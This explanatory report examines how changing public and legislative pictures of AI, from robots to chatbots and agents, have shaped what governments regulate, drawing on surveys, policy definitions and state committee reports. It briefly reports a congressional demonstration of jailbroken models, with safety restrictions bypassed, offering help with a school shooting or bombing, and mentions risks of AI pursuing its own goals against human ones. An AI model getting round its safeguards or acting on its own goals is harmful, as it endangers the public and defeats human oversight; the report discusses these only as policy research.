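# How changing ideas of what AI is have shaped what governments regulate

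## What people have meant by AI, from robots to agents

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that seem to take thought, such as recognising speech, planning a route or holding a conversation. Researchers held the field's first workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In ordinary speech, "AI" has mostly meant whichever of the field's products people had met or heard about, and those have changed several times. In the late 1980s, newspapers used the term in stories about space weapons. By 2016 the stories were about driverless cars, and in 2026 Americans most often think of chatbots. Governments have paid for AI research through most of these changes, and in the past decade they have also begun to write laws about AI.

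If lawmakers regulate only the AI they have in mind, other kinds might go unregulated until they hurt someone. Or the lawmakers' idea of AI might matter very little, because a statute's wording can be far broader than anything its drafters pictured, and because lobbying and scandal may influence the law more.

By AI, people have mostly meant five kinds of system. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with an arm, wheels or a weapon. An automated decision system is software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as who gets bail, a benefit or a job interview, and those people often never learn that it exists. A social bot is a social media account that is run by software but passes for a person. A chatbot is a program that converses in everyday language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A companion chatbot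 is one that people use for emotional or social relationships. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little supervision.

These kinds of AI overlap, and they are increasingly built on the same models. A general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can do many different tasks, can be used in both a chatbot and an agent. The distinctions between the five kinds therefore depend at least as much on what people imagine as on the technology. This report uses the term *picture of AI* for the kind of system a person has in mind when they hear "AI".

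### Frames, agendas and blind spots

A picture of AI is different from a *frame*, which is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its aspects. Two legislators can both picture a chatbot but frame it differently, one talking about economic growth and the other about lonely teenagers. The distinction matters because either can change without the other. A campaign can change the frame, for example, and a new product can change the picture.

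Political scientists use *agenda-setting* for the process by which some problems and not others come up for government decision. Legislatures have little time, and most problems never get a hearing. A *focusing event*, something sudden and visible such as a death or a break-in, can move a problem ahead of others. Pictures could matter at this stage, because people can see a robot arm kill a worker, but when a benefits program wrongly turns away a thousand applicants, each is told in a private letter. *Regulatory attention* is what lawmakers and agencies end up spending effort on, in hearings, bills, enforcement and public statements.

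How people picture AI could also matter later, when someone writes a law's *scope definition*, the wording that sets which systems the law covers. A drafter who pictures a robot may write "machine" when "system" would cover much more.

It is easy to tell this story about any law at all. Take a statute, wait ten years, find a harm that it does not cover, and announce that its authors were thinking of the wrong thing. With hindsight every law looks blind, and a theory that every law confirms explains nothing. A stricter test is necessary. An omission counts here as a *blind spot* only if:

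1. someone had stated the risk at the time;
2. the law's scope left that risk out;
3. a feasible alternative wording would have covered it.

Suppose a city council, worried about delivery robots on its pavements, passes a safety ordinance for "machines that move without a driver". Two years later, a reporter finds that landlords in the city have been using software to reject tenants, which the ordinance does not cover. If nobody had warned about tenant screening when the council met, the council was as ignorant as everyone else, which is a different failing. Even if somebody had warned about it, it is hard to see what wording would have turned a pavement ordinance into a housing law, so the omission probably fails the test. The same omission would probably pass if the council had been debating a general ordinance on automated systems and had then written "machines" into it.

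The requirement that someone had stated the risk is fairly easy to meet for AI, because novelists and professors have predicted so many risks. The result therefore depends mostly on the question of wording. An omission can also pass the whole test even if a picture of AI didn't cause it. For example, a committee may have had no authority over housing, or landlords may have lobbied effectively.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

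The longest record of what the public read about AI comes from the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) took more than three million of its articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three crowd workers to rate each of these paragraphs, over 8,000 in total, for its relevance to AI, its optimism, and the particular hopes and fears in it. They also calculated which of the subject keywords the newspaper attaches to its articles had the strongest statistical association with AI coverage in each five-year period.

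The keywords change considerably over time. For 1986 to 1989 they include space weapons, speech and automation, and one article from the time discussed whether AI might help control the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Science fiction and supercomputers appear in the early 1990s, and chess in the late 1990s, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The keywords for the early 2000s include drones, dolls and vacuum cleaners, and those for the late 2000s include search engines and voice recognition. After 2010 they include driverless vehicles, computer vision, "empathy" and "doomsday". In at least one case, regulators were dealing with the same kind of AI that newspapers were covering. A 2016 article reported that US vehicle safety regulators were willing to consider the AI system in a Google car its driver under federal law.

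The keyword "robot" appeared in every period, so Fast and Horvitz left it out of their lists. It was so constant partly because "robot" was one of the three search terms, so a story about robots could enter the collection without using the words "artificial intelligence" if the crowd workers thought it related to AI. But older coverage also mentioned robots more often than AI. Among abstracts of Times articles from 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz found 247 that mention robots and only 40 that mention AI, the earliest of them from 1977. In the 1950s the robots were mostly missiles ("the almost human robot of the skies"), and in the 1960s and 1970s they were mostly in space. The first report of a death, in which a robot arm killed a factory worker, appeared in the early 1980s, as did the first article about fears that AI would take jobs.

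Fears of losing human control over AI also grew, and the share of AI articles that raise the idea more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The rise was from a small base, with only 231 mentions in the whole collection over thirty years, and one worker's vote was enough to count a mention. Fast and Horvitz chose the one-vote threshold after testing it on mentions of military uses of AI. One vote caught every true case but was wrong about a fifth of the time, while requiring two votes produced no false positives but missed 41% of the cases. They found a similar upward trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, which suggests the rise may not have been limited to one newspaper. Coverage as a whole remained optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic.

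The study cannot show how often the Times wrote about decision algorithms, because the workers chose from a fixed list of concerns that had no entry for software that treats people unfairly. The list covered loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics, slow progress, a harmful "singularity" (runaway machine intelligence) and a harmful merging of humans with machines. Fast and Horvitz knew about unfair software, and their introduction cites the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of racial bias in criminal sentencing software, but it did not become a category. This is a small example of how an issue can be left out even when researchers know about it.

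### Robots in people's own words

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people in the United Kingdom how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend. Of the 1,078 people surveyed, 85% had heard of AI, and 622 gave an answer. About 42% of the answers described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. The researchers accepted this as a plausible definition, and it was more common than they had expected. Another 12% of the answers contained a hope or a fear, and 36 people offered little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

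A quarter of the answers, 156 of them, mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues summarize this as 25% who "thought it meant robots", which somewhat overstates the result. Someone who writes that AI is what makes robots clever has mentioned robots without confusing the two. The 25% also counts only people who answered the question, and the share of everyone surveyed is about one in seven.

Cave and colleagues thought that associating AI with robots could do harm. They warned that someone who imagines AI with a body may worry about "gun-toting killer robots" and neglect the bias of algorithms already in use. This is the blind-spot worry applied to the public. Cave and colleagues did not test this possibility. The rest of their survey could not have tested it either, because the eight hopes and fears it asked about, from living for ever to a machine uprising, did not include an unfair decision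 by a computer.

The association between AI and robots looked even stronger in the United States. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). "Robot", "android" or a similar term made up 36.7% of the answers. Existing technologies, such as computers and speech recognition, made up 20.4%, and future technologies, often represented by film characters, made up 11%.

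Yet when Nader and colleagues asked the same people whether they tended to think of AI as having a body, only 16.3% said yes, while 18.9% thought of it as disembodied and about half said it depended on the context. "Robot" seems to be partly just the handiest word, and someone who gives it when asked for a single word may still have a flexible idea of what AI is.

Specialists have been more certain about what the public thinks. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that experts interviewed about the stories people tell of AI kept returning to humanoid machines. Their most common example was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One scholar in the arts and humanities called the robot as servant or killer a "very common and very problematic narrative". Such interviews are good evidence of what experts believe the public imagines,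 but weaker evidence of what the public does imagine. The 42% in the British survey who described a thinking computer are a reason for caution.

### The AI that people did not notice

Another way to learn what people think of as AI is to ask them which everyday products use it. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a survey of 11,004 US adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Each of six multiple-choice questions listed four products or services, one of which used AI. Respondents did best on fitness trackers (68% right), followed by customer-service chatbots, shopping recommendations, cameras that recognise faces and music playlists. They did worst on email spam sorting (51% right). Only 30% answered all six questions correctly,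 and 31% answered two or fewer correctly.

Education made a large difference. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six examples right, against 14% of those who had gone no further than high school. Lawmakers are well educated, so they would presumably score nearer the top. That may not help them much in recognising automated decision systems, because Pew asked about AI that consumers meet, and none of its six examples was software that decides about a person's job, loan or liberty.

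Nader and colleagues summarise a 2019 American survey by Dafoe and Zhang, in which most respondents saw AI in driverless cars and virtual assistants but not in Google's search engine or Netflix's recommendations. Respondents also thought it unlikely that AI would cause bias in criminal justice within the next ten years. Nader and colleagues point out that it already had by then. The British results look similar. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey of August 2023, 4,225 people could choose up to three risks as the greatest. Of these, 45% chose job losses, 34% chose loss of human control, and 14% chose biased AI that leads to unfair outcomes.

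These people saw the risk on a list and ranked it low, so they did not overlook it. A legislator could do the same, and the resulting law might look exactly like one written by someone who had never thought of the risk. Surveys of the public cannot show which of these happened, but the difference matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by correcting people's ideas of what AI is.

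### Chatbots move to the front

By the summer of 2023, Americans associated AI with chatbots and text generators as well as robots. That August, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what first comes to mind when they think of AI, once in their own words and once with a list of ten options. From the list, 20% picked robotic automation systems, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer-support chatbots. People aged 45 and over leaned towards robotics and younger adults towards text generation. In the respondents' own words, the most common themes were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants.

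So within a single poll, whether robots came first depended on the format. The list had one entry for robotic systems but split software that writes and talks across at least two. Text generation and customer-support chatbots together total 23%, just ahead of robotic systems.

Researchers for the UK government survey asked people in the summer of 2022, and again in August 2023, for one word that best represented how they felt about AI. "Scary" was the most frequent answer both times, and its lead grew. "Robot" fell from second place to fifth. The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is the obvious explanation, but two rounds aren't enough to prove it. "Robot" is also slightly odd evidence because it isn't a feeling, but the number of people who gave it anyway in 2022 suggests that the word came to mind readily.

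*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer series of surveys. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked about a thousand Americans a month, with a few gaps, to complete the phrase "AI is like...", and collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors. They grouped similar answers with software, sorted the groups by hand, and identified twenty dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

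To track how human these metaphors were, they used a language model as a measuring instrument. Take "AI is a teacher". The model estimates how probable the sentence is with "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and how probable it is with "it". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

$$A = \log \frac{P_{\text{human}}}{P_{\text{non-human}}}$$

A score above zero means that the metaphor treats AI more like a person than a thing. On this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and a related measure of warmth (friendliness and good intentions) rose by 41%. The series begins after ChatGPT had spread, so it cannot show which ideas of AI the chatbot displaced. It does suggest that people's ideas kept changing after the product had become familiar, towards something with a personality, though not necessarily a metal body.

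The most recent figures come from February 2026, when the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots came first with 29%. Robots and science fiction together had 8%, images and videos 7%, and generative AI and language models 6%. Pew had never asked this question before, so it has no earlier figure for comparison (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Familiarity probably explains much of the result, since 49% of adults used chatbots by then. Only 4% of adults used them for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice.

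Pew's full list of answers includes a category for "AI agents and agentic AI", marked with an asterisk, which means less than half of one per cent, or at most about 25 people in a sample of that size. Driverless cars, so prominent in the newspaper keywords ten years earlier, also have an asterisk. Software that makes decisions about people has no category. The closest categories for social bots are social media (2%) and scams, fraud and impersonation (1%). Some answers about either social bots or decision-making software may be among the 16% that Pew labelled "other".

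Americans have opinions about agents, even though they do not think of them when somebody says "AI". When YouGov asked them directly about AI that shops on its user's behalf, four in five already had a fairly definite view of how much freedom it should have: 56% said they would not let it shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction.

Robots' share of the answers was 25% in 2019, 37% in 2020, 20% in 2023 and 8% in 2026, but these figures can't be read as a trend because the surveys measured different things. The first figure is British and the others are American. The 2019 figure counts any mention of a robot in a sentence of explanation, the 2020 figure comes from sorting single words, the 2023 figure is a choice from a menu, and the 2026 figure is a first association that includes science fiction. Two surveys of Americans about fitness trackers show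 how much the question format can affect results. In December 2022, 68% of Pew's respondents picked a fitness tracker as the product that uses AI, from a list whose other entries were a thermometer, a home COVID test and a pulse oximeter. Eight months later, YouGov asked whether a fitness tracker is an example of AI, so respondents could not reach the answer by elimination, and 46% said that it was.

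The direction of change is still probably right, since the repeated British question and the growth in chatbot use both support it, but the size of the change is unknown. None of these samples consisted of lawmakers, who read the same newspapers but also receive briefings, meet lobbyists and get letters from constituents. How lawmakers define AI in policy documents, and whether public attention influences them, are separate questions with their own evidence.

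### Films and what people expect of AI

People's picture of AI may be only the first word that comes to mind. It would matter to regulation only if it changed what they expect AI to do. The closest test of this in the surveys is the other half of Nader and colleagues' study. They asked people whether entertainment media portray AI realistically, and compared the answers with what the same people thought AI could do.

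Where people said they got their information made little difference to their views. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Whether they found the portrayals realistic mattered more. Among people who took a side on whether they could develop an emotional relationship with an AI, 42% of those who found the portrayals realistic thought they could, against 15% of those who found them unrealistic. Those who found the portrayals realistic were less likely, however, to say that AI could replace human jobs (54% against 69%) or carry out surveillance on people (45% against 59%).

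One would expect that pattern if a vivid picture crowds out duller worries. The result for world takeover, which sounds the most like a film, is the least certain. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but their published counts give 24% of the believers and 19% of the doubters. If the groups did not really differ, a standard test on those counts alone gives a nearly one in five chance of a gap at least that large. (Their own test may have included people who took neither side.) The believers were also much more optimistic about AI's future, which could by itself explain why they worried less about jobs and surveillance.

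The study cannot establish whether portrayals of AI shape people's views or their existing views shape which portrayals they find realistic. For example, 54% of respondents rated the AI in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, as realistic, but some may have done so because they already hoped for an AI partner. To test whether portrayals affect views on policy, a researcher would have to randomly assign people different portrayals and compare their views afterwards.

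## The view that lawmakers regulate the AI they imagine

The view that lawmakers regulate the AI they imagine and overlook the rest is attractive partly because nobody in the story has to be lazy or corrupt. Each person does something sensible with what the last one handed over:

1. A picture of AI suggests a typical harm. A legislator who thinks of a robot thinks next of a robot injuring someone.
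2. The harm suggests a remedy and an agency to enforce it. Injuries call for safety tests and an off switch, and a product-safety regulator already knows how to require those.
3. Drafters build the scope definition around the remedy. Off switches suit machines that move, so the bill covers "machines that sense their surroundings and act on them".
4. Officials apply the definition to real systems. A welfare office looks at its software for flagging suspicious benefit claims, finds nothing that moves, and leaves it off the list.

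If lawmakers picture AI as a robot and write the law narrowly, the wording can still limit what the law covers after nobody holds that picture. A welfare official may understand a piece of software and still be right that the law does not cover it. The mistake can also enter later, when a law's wording is broad but the official who applies it reads it narrowly. Fixing narrow wording takes an amendment, but guidance or training might be enough to correct an official's narrow reading.

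Anecdotes readily link how lawmakers picture AI to the harms they worry about. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) mentions an April 2026 briefing at which members of the US House saw "jailbroken" AI models, whose safety restrictions had been bypassed. The demonstration included ways to use the models for a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary", and committee members said it had given them new urgency about regulating AI. Vivid examples can evidently alarm lawmakers, at least on the day, but it is harder to establish whether that alarm affects the wording of laws. The best evidence on that concerns definitions.

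### How policy documents define AI

In 2019, Krafft, Young and colleagues compared what AI researchers mean by "AI" with what policy documents mean by it, in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020). They used a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts definitions by whether they compare AI with humans or with an ideal standard, such as accomplishing a set goal, and by whether they concern thinking or behaviour. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, for example, is about getting computers to do things that take intelligence when humans do them, so it counts as human behaviour. Google's, "computer programming that learns and adapts", counts as ideal thinking.

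In the first of two surveys, 98 AI researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six devices and were asked whether each was an AI-based technology. Almost all (93%) agreed at least somewhat that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was. 80% said the same of the cameras that police use to read licence plates automatically, and 74% of software that compares a suspect's photograph with jail booking photos. Only 11% said so of a heat-sensing camera, and nobody did of binoculars. The researchers disagreed most about the only robot on the list, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI.

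Krafft and colleagues also invited these researchers to define AI in their own words. Eighteen did, and 72% of their definitions appealed to an ideal standard. A second survey offered 86 researchers four definitions, one of each type, and 65% chose one that appealed to an ideal standard as the best. In the same survey, 66% said that ideal thinking or ideal behaviour mattered most in characterising AI.

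To see how policy documents define AI, Krafft and colleagues took 40 English-language documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research organisation. Fifteen of the 40 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions the documents gave, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

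Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions of this kind best fit hypothetical future machines, so policymakers who use them may neglect systems already in use. The researchers they surveyed did not seem to share that focus on future machines. Most agreed that discrimination (83%) and economic inequality (82%) were relevant issues for AI, but only 42% said the same about a threat to humanity's existence.

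The evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If each of the 25 documents with a definition supplied one, 57% is about 14 definitions, compared with 5 of the 18 that researchers wrote. With numbers this small, a gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the groups did not differ. The second survey is better evidence of what researchers prefer, though choosing from four options isn't the same as writing a definition. The word search is an even cruder measure. Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, as one that would cover licence-plate readers. The word search would have counted this definition as human-like because it contains the phrase "human-defined objectives".

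These documents are also uncertain evidence about lawmakers. Many came from companies and non-governmental organisations, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and guidelines are not laws. The European Commission, which does propose laws, used a definition that Krafft and colleagues classed as describing ideal behaviour. In a 2018 report called *Algorithms in decision-making*, a British House of Commons committee described AI as simulating "elements of human behaviour" but still focused on software already in use. Krafft and colleagues measured the wording of definitions and inferred neglect from it.

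A definition that compares machines with humans doesn't have to be narrow. People can read licence plates, so a camera that reads them arguably does something that takes intelligence when a human does it. An official could include or exclude the camera under the same definition, depending on what the official thought AI was.

### Licence-plate readers in Seattle

Krafft and colleagues chose licence-plate readers because officials in Seattle had made that judgement. In 2017, the city passed an ordinance that required it to publish a list of its surveillance technologies and write an impact report on them, with input from community representatives. Some of the same researchers then studied how city staff carried out the ordinance. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the staff did not consider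 any of the technologies in their portfolio to be algorithmic systems, although several used machine learning to read characters or recognise faces. The staff concentrated on what data the technologies collected and what that meant for privacy.

This is the best real example of the last step in the mechanism, because the people applying a law did not recognise that plate readers were algorithmic, though four in five AI researchers call them AI. That could have practical consequences. An official who thinks of a plate reader as a way of collecting data will ask who can see the data and for how long, while one who thinks of it as software that makes judgements will also ask how often it misreads a plate and what happens to the driver when it does. Katell and colleagues cite evidence that plate readers had led to unwarranted police stops.

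But Seattle's law did cover the cameras. Police plate readers are on the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* because the ordinance covers surveillance technology, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Staff asked about surveillance because they were applying a surveillance law. The case therefore does not meet the test for a blind spot.

Legislators can also restrict a technology without deciding whether it is AI. In March 2026, Washington State passed its first limits on licence-plate readers, and some police departments switched theirs off while they worked out how to comply, according to Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026). Supporters of the law had warned that police data could reach federal agencies, a concern that applies whether or not the cameras count as AI.

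The staff's judgement would matter much more under a law that covered only "AI" or "algorithmic systems", because they would have exempted everything in their portfolio. Katell and colleagues responded by designing a flowchart for identifying such systems by what they do. They first meant it for government employees, but a civil rights organisation they worked with persuaded them to write for community groups instead. They avoided questions found in other guides to AI, such as whether a system can "see", because these compare software with people. Their approach is broad enough that even Microsoft Excel can qualify, if an agency uses a spreadsheet to make decisions about people. A law with that scope would avoid the Seattle mistake, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary office work.

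### When AI looks too ordinary

Krafft and colleagues, like the British researchers who surveyed the public about "scary robots", worry that picturing AI as human-like leads people to overlook the software already in use. Others agree that lawmakers have the wrong picture, but think lawmakers know AI as an everyday convenience and so fail to notice how capable general-purpose models have become.

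Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in an October 2025 speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and hopes they are only clothes on a chair. Clark said some people were spending huge sums to persuade everyone that AI is "just a tool". Clark called it "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and cited signs that a recent Anthropic model could tell something about its own situation. Clark would see a lawmaker who thought of AI as a creature as the start of a solution, while Krafft and colleagues would presumably see an example of the problem.

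Leticia García Martínez (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80 to 85% of the British parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Most of the parliamentarians' experience came from occasionally using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example to help with a speech. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". García Martínez also quotes the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who sympathises with people who meet a clumsy customer-service bot and think, "This is what's going to take over the world?"

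This evidence has weaknesses, since it is a campaigner's own estimate, drawn from politicians who agreed to a meeting. But it suggests that by 2025 a typical British legislator was more likely to know AI as a mediocre writing assistant than as a humanoid robot, which fits the public surveys.

By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, which says that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. By July, over 125 UK lawmakers backed the call for the government to recognise that threat, Fortune (2026) reported. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 signatures, when supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents wrote in. The most useful prop in the meetings was a list of Nobel laureates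 and company heads who had signed a warning about extinction. Trust in colleagues and famous names could explain many of the signatures, however the signers pictured AI, so the campaign may not show that lawmakers support different rules once someone corrects their picture of it.

García Martínez also jokes that one robot doing a backflip makes people feel what is coming more than any polished pitch does. If that is right, robots, which supposedly distract lawmakers from real AI, might lead them to take advanced AI seriously.

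Opponents of regulation also use the argument that lawmakers rely on everyday ideas of AI. *Chatbots are not AI*, from the American policy group the Cicero Institute, says that public debate about AI is usually about chatbots, and that regulating AI as if it were only chatbots "misjudges the technology based on its most visible form". It gives examples of AI systems that people overlook, which predict the structure of proteins, find cancers in scans and plan delivery routes. It concludes that heavy regulation of chatbots could slow down all of these, because they depend on the same research. Clark and the Cicero Institute both say that a chatbot is a poor guide to what AI is, but they disagree about whether the less visible side of AI is mainly a danger or an opportunity.

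A picture of AI therefore does not settle what the law should be. The two versions of the view also make the problem of hindsight worse, because someone can say that legislators who passed a bill on biased hiring software were thinking only of everyday AI, and that those who passed one on runaway superintelligence were too influenced by films. To test the view, a researcher would have to find out what lawmakers pictured before they wrote the law. A single legislator might even overlook both a benefits algorithm and a highly capable agent, if they associate AI with *The Terminator*, dismiss that as fiction, and otherwise know only ChatGPT.

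### The risks that state committees list

The two versions make different predictions about which risks lawmakers will neglect, and a study of American state governments gives some idea of which is closer. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. The researchers recorded every risk the reports mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research. The table gives the share of committee reports, and of documents in the catalogue, that mention each risk.

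| Risk | Committee reports | Research catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
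| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. The table's figure corresponds to three.)

Discrimination is at the top of the committees' list, and no report mentions AI that pursues its own goals. If concern about human-like machines were crowding out concern about the harms of existing software, discrimination should be near the bottom. The worry of Krafft and colleagues therefore looks wrong as a description of American state legislators in the mid-2020s, and Clark's looks closer. Researchers have used experiments to test the separate question of whether attention to one kind of risk takes attention from another.

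The committees mentioned unfair discrimination more often than false information, which still counts somewhat against the view that lawmakers' image of AI determines which harms they focus on. All but one of the committees date from 2023 or 2024, after ChatGPT had become famous, and California's and Illinois's had "generative AI" in their titles. Committees with chatbots in mind might be expected to list false information first, although chatbots can also produce unfair discrimination.

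States also have ordinary reasons to leave out the more dramatic risks. They run schools, courts and benefits offices, while weapons and national security are mostly federal responsibilities. Some committees may have considered a rogue AI and thought it too unlikely to mention, and Migineishvili and colleagues did not interview members to find out. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, but length alone is a poor explanation for the omissions. Short reports would be expected to leave out risks of every kind, yet discrimination is about as common in the reports as in the catalogue.

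Who spoke to the committees may also have mattered. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. Across the 18 reports, committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they listed no risks for agriculture.

Definitions had not improved much since 2019. Some reports still offered none, and Oregon's committee existed largely to produce one. Several committees used comparisons instead. Illinois likened generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts likened AI to the space race. Migineishvili and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could affect which remedies lawmakers choose. A government that sees AI as a space race might fund research and think about national security, while one that sees it as another internet might think about open standards and consumer rights. This is the clearest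 example of how an idea of AI could lead to a particular remedy, but the researchers did not check whether Massachusetts's recommendations followed from its metaphor.

The reports date from 2020 to 2025 and do not represent the views of Congress. At a House subcommittee's roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", the conversation soon turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country, according to an account published by Rep. Min's office. Academics and AI company executives also took part, so the subject may have come from them rather than from the members' own ideas about AI.

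## The views that events, interests or legal drafting matter more

Some explanations of what governments regulate give lawmakers' ideas about AI a much smaller role. One view is that events, organised interests and rivalry between countries determine which issues come up for action, and that people then choose a picture of AI to fit. Another is that the problem lies in drafting, and that a law should name the risks, uses or capabilities it targets and avoid the word "AI", whatever lawmakers imagine AI to be.

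### Solutions that wait for a problem

If a picture of AI steers a law, the picture comes first and the remedy follows from it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that remedies often come first. Kingdon studied how the US federal government chooses what to work on, and described three largely independent "streams", which Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016):

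- Problems are conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, perhaps because of an accident or a worrying statistic.
- Policies are proposals that specialists, such as congressional staff, academics and lobbyists, circulate and revise, often for years.
- Politics covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

Occasionally a *policy window* opens, when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in power have a reason to adopt it. Windows are brief, and most close before anyone uses them. The "policy entrepreneurs" who do use them already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

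Suppose a consumer group has spent five years promoting a law that would make companies report serious software failures, and no legislator is interested. Then a delivery robot injures a child, just after an election won by a party that wants to look tough on technology companies. The group renames its proposal the Robot Safety Act, and it passes. The law covers all the software that the group had in mind five years earlier, and the accident affected only its title and when it passed. Someone who later read only the title would think that the legislators' idea of AI had determined what they regulated.

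Kingdon thought a proposal could succeed in this way only if it was technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to both the public and elected officials. A dramatic event may not hold attention for long unless it confirms an existing worry. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, lawmakers may neglect a risk they understand because nobody has offered them a solution.

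Kingdon's multiple streams framework is popular partly because it is loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later accounts of the framework, but only 334 that set out to apply it. Critics complain that researchers who apply it use the same terms to mean different things. Hindsight is a problem for this framework too, because almost any law can be described afterwards as the result of somebody using a policy window.

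### The early American agenda

Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023) is the most detailed test of these ideas on AI. Schiff analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had posted on its AI website as key to its strategy. They included reports, strategies, budgets and statements of ethical principles, and most came from the executive branch. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, statistics, problems, solutions and frames they mentioned.

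Schiff divided most of these labels into "traditional" ones, about growth, technical progress and competition between countries, and "transformative" ones, about social and ethical harm. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were traditional, as were 84% of the statistics and other indicators. Only 10 documents referred to a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 referred to at least one traditional event. By then the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, but the documents mentioned very little of this.

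The crashes don't fit well with the view that how people picture AI determines which issues governments take up. A car that hits someone is much easier to picture than a biased hiring program, yet neither got much attention.

An ethical frame appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 with an innovation frame, and 41 mentioned fairness or bias. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. The documents also tended to treat ethical aims as means to other ends. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, wrote that building public trust could protect the department's own reputation.

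Schiff suggests several reasons. Officials could propose a technical fix more easily for privacy than for inequality, and broad social reform may have been more than American policymakers would accept. Agencies also kept to their usual work. A road-safety agency knows how to deal with the safety of driverless cars but has no obvious way to deal with inequality across society.

The study gives stronger evidence for the influence of economic interests than for that of events. Schiff counted even technical advances and companies' adoption of AI as focusing events, and a stricter count would find few in the documents. Rivalry between countries also mattered less than one might expect, since geopolitics was the most frequent frame in only four documents.

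Only Schiff labelled the paragraphs, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. The choice of documents also favours economic themes, because many responded to executive orders and an initiative meant to maintain American leadership in AI. Schiff did not study lobbying or congressional hearings, so the results show what the executive branch stressed but not who persuaded it to. Schiff also did not record what kind of AI each document was about.

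### The race with China

By 2026, rivalry with China had become one of the most common arguments about AI in Congress. Senator Ted Cruz warned about losing the lead to China and Russia at a 2016 hearing, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Ten years later, Representative Blake Moore complained that the phrase was now "commonplace" and asked what strategies went with it.

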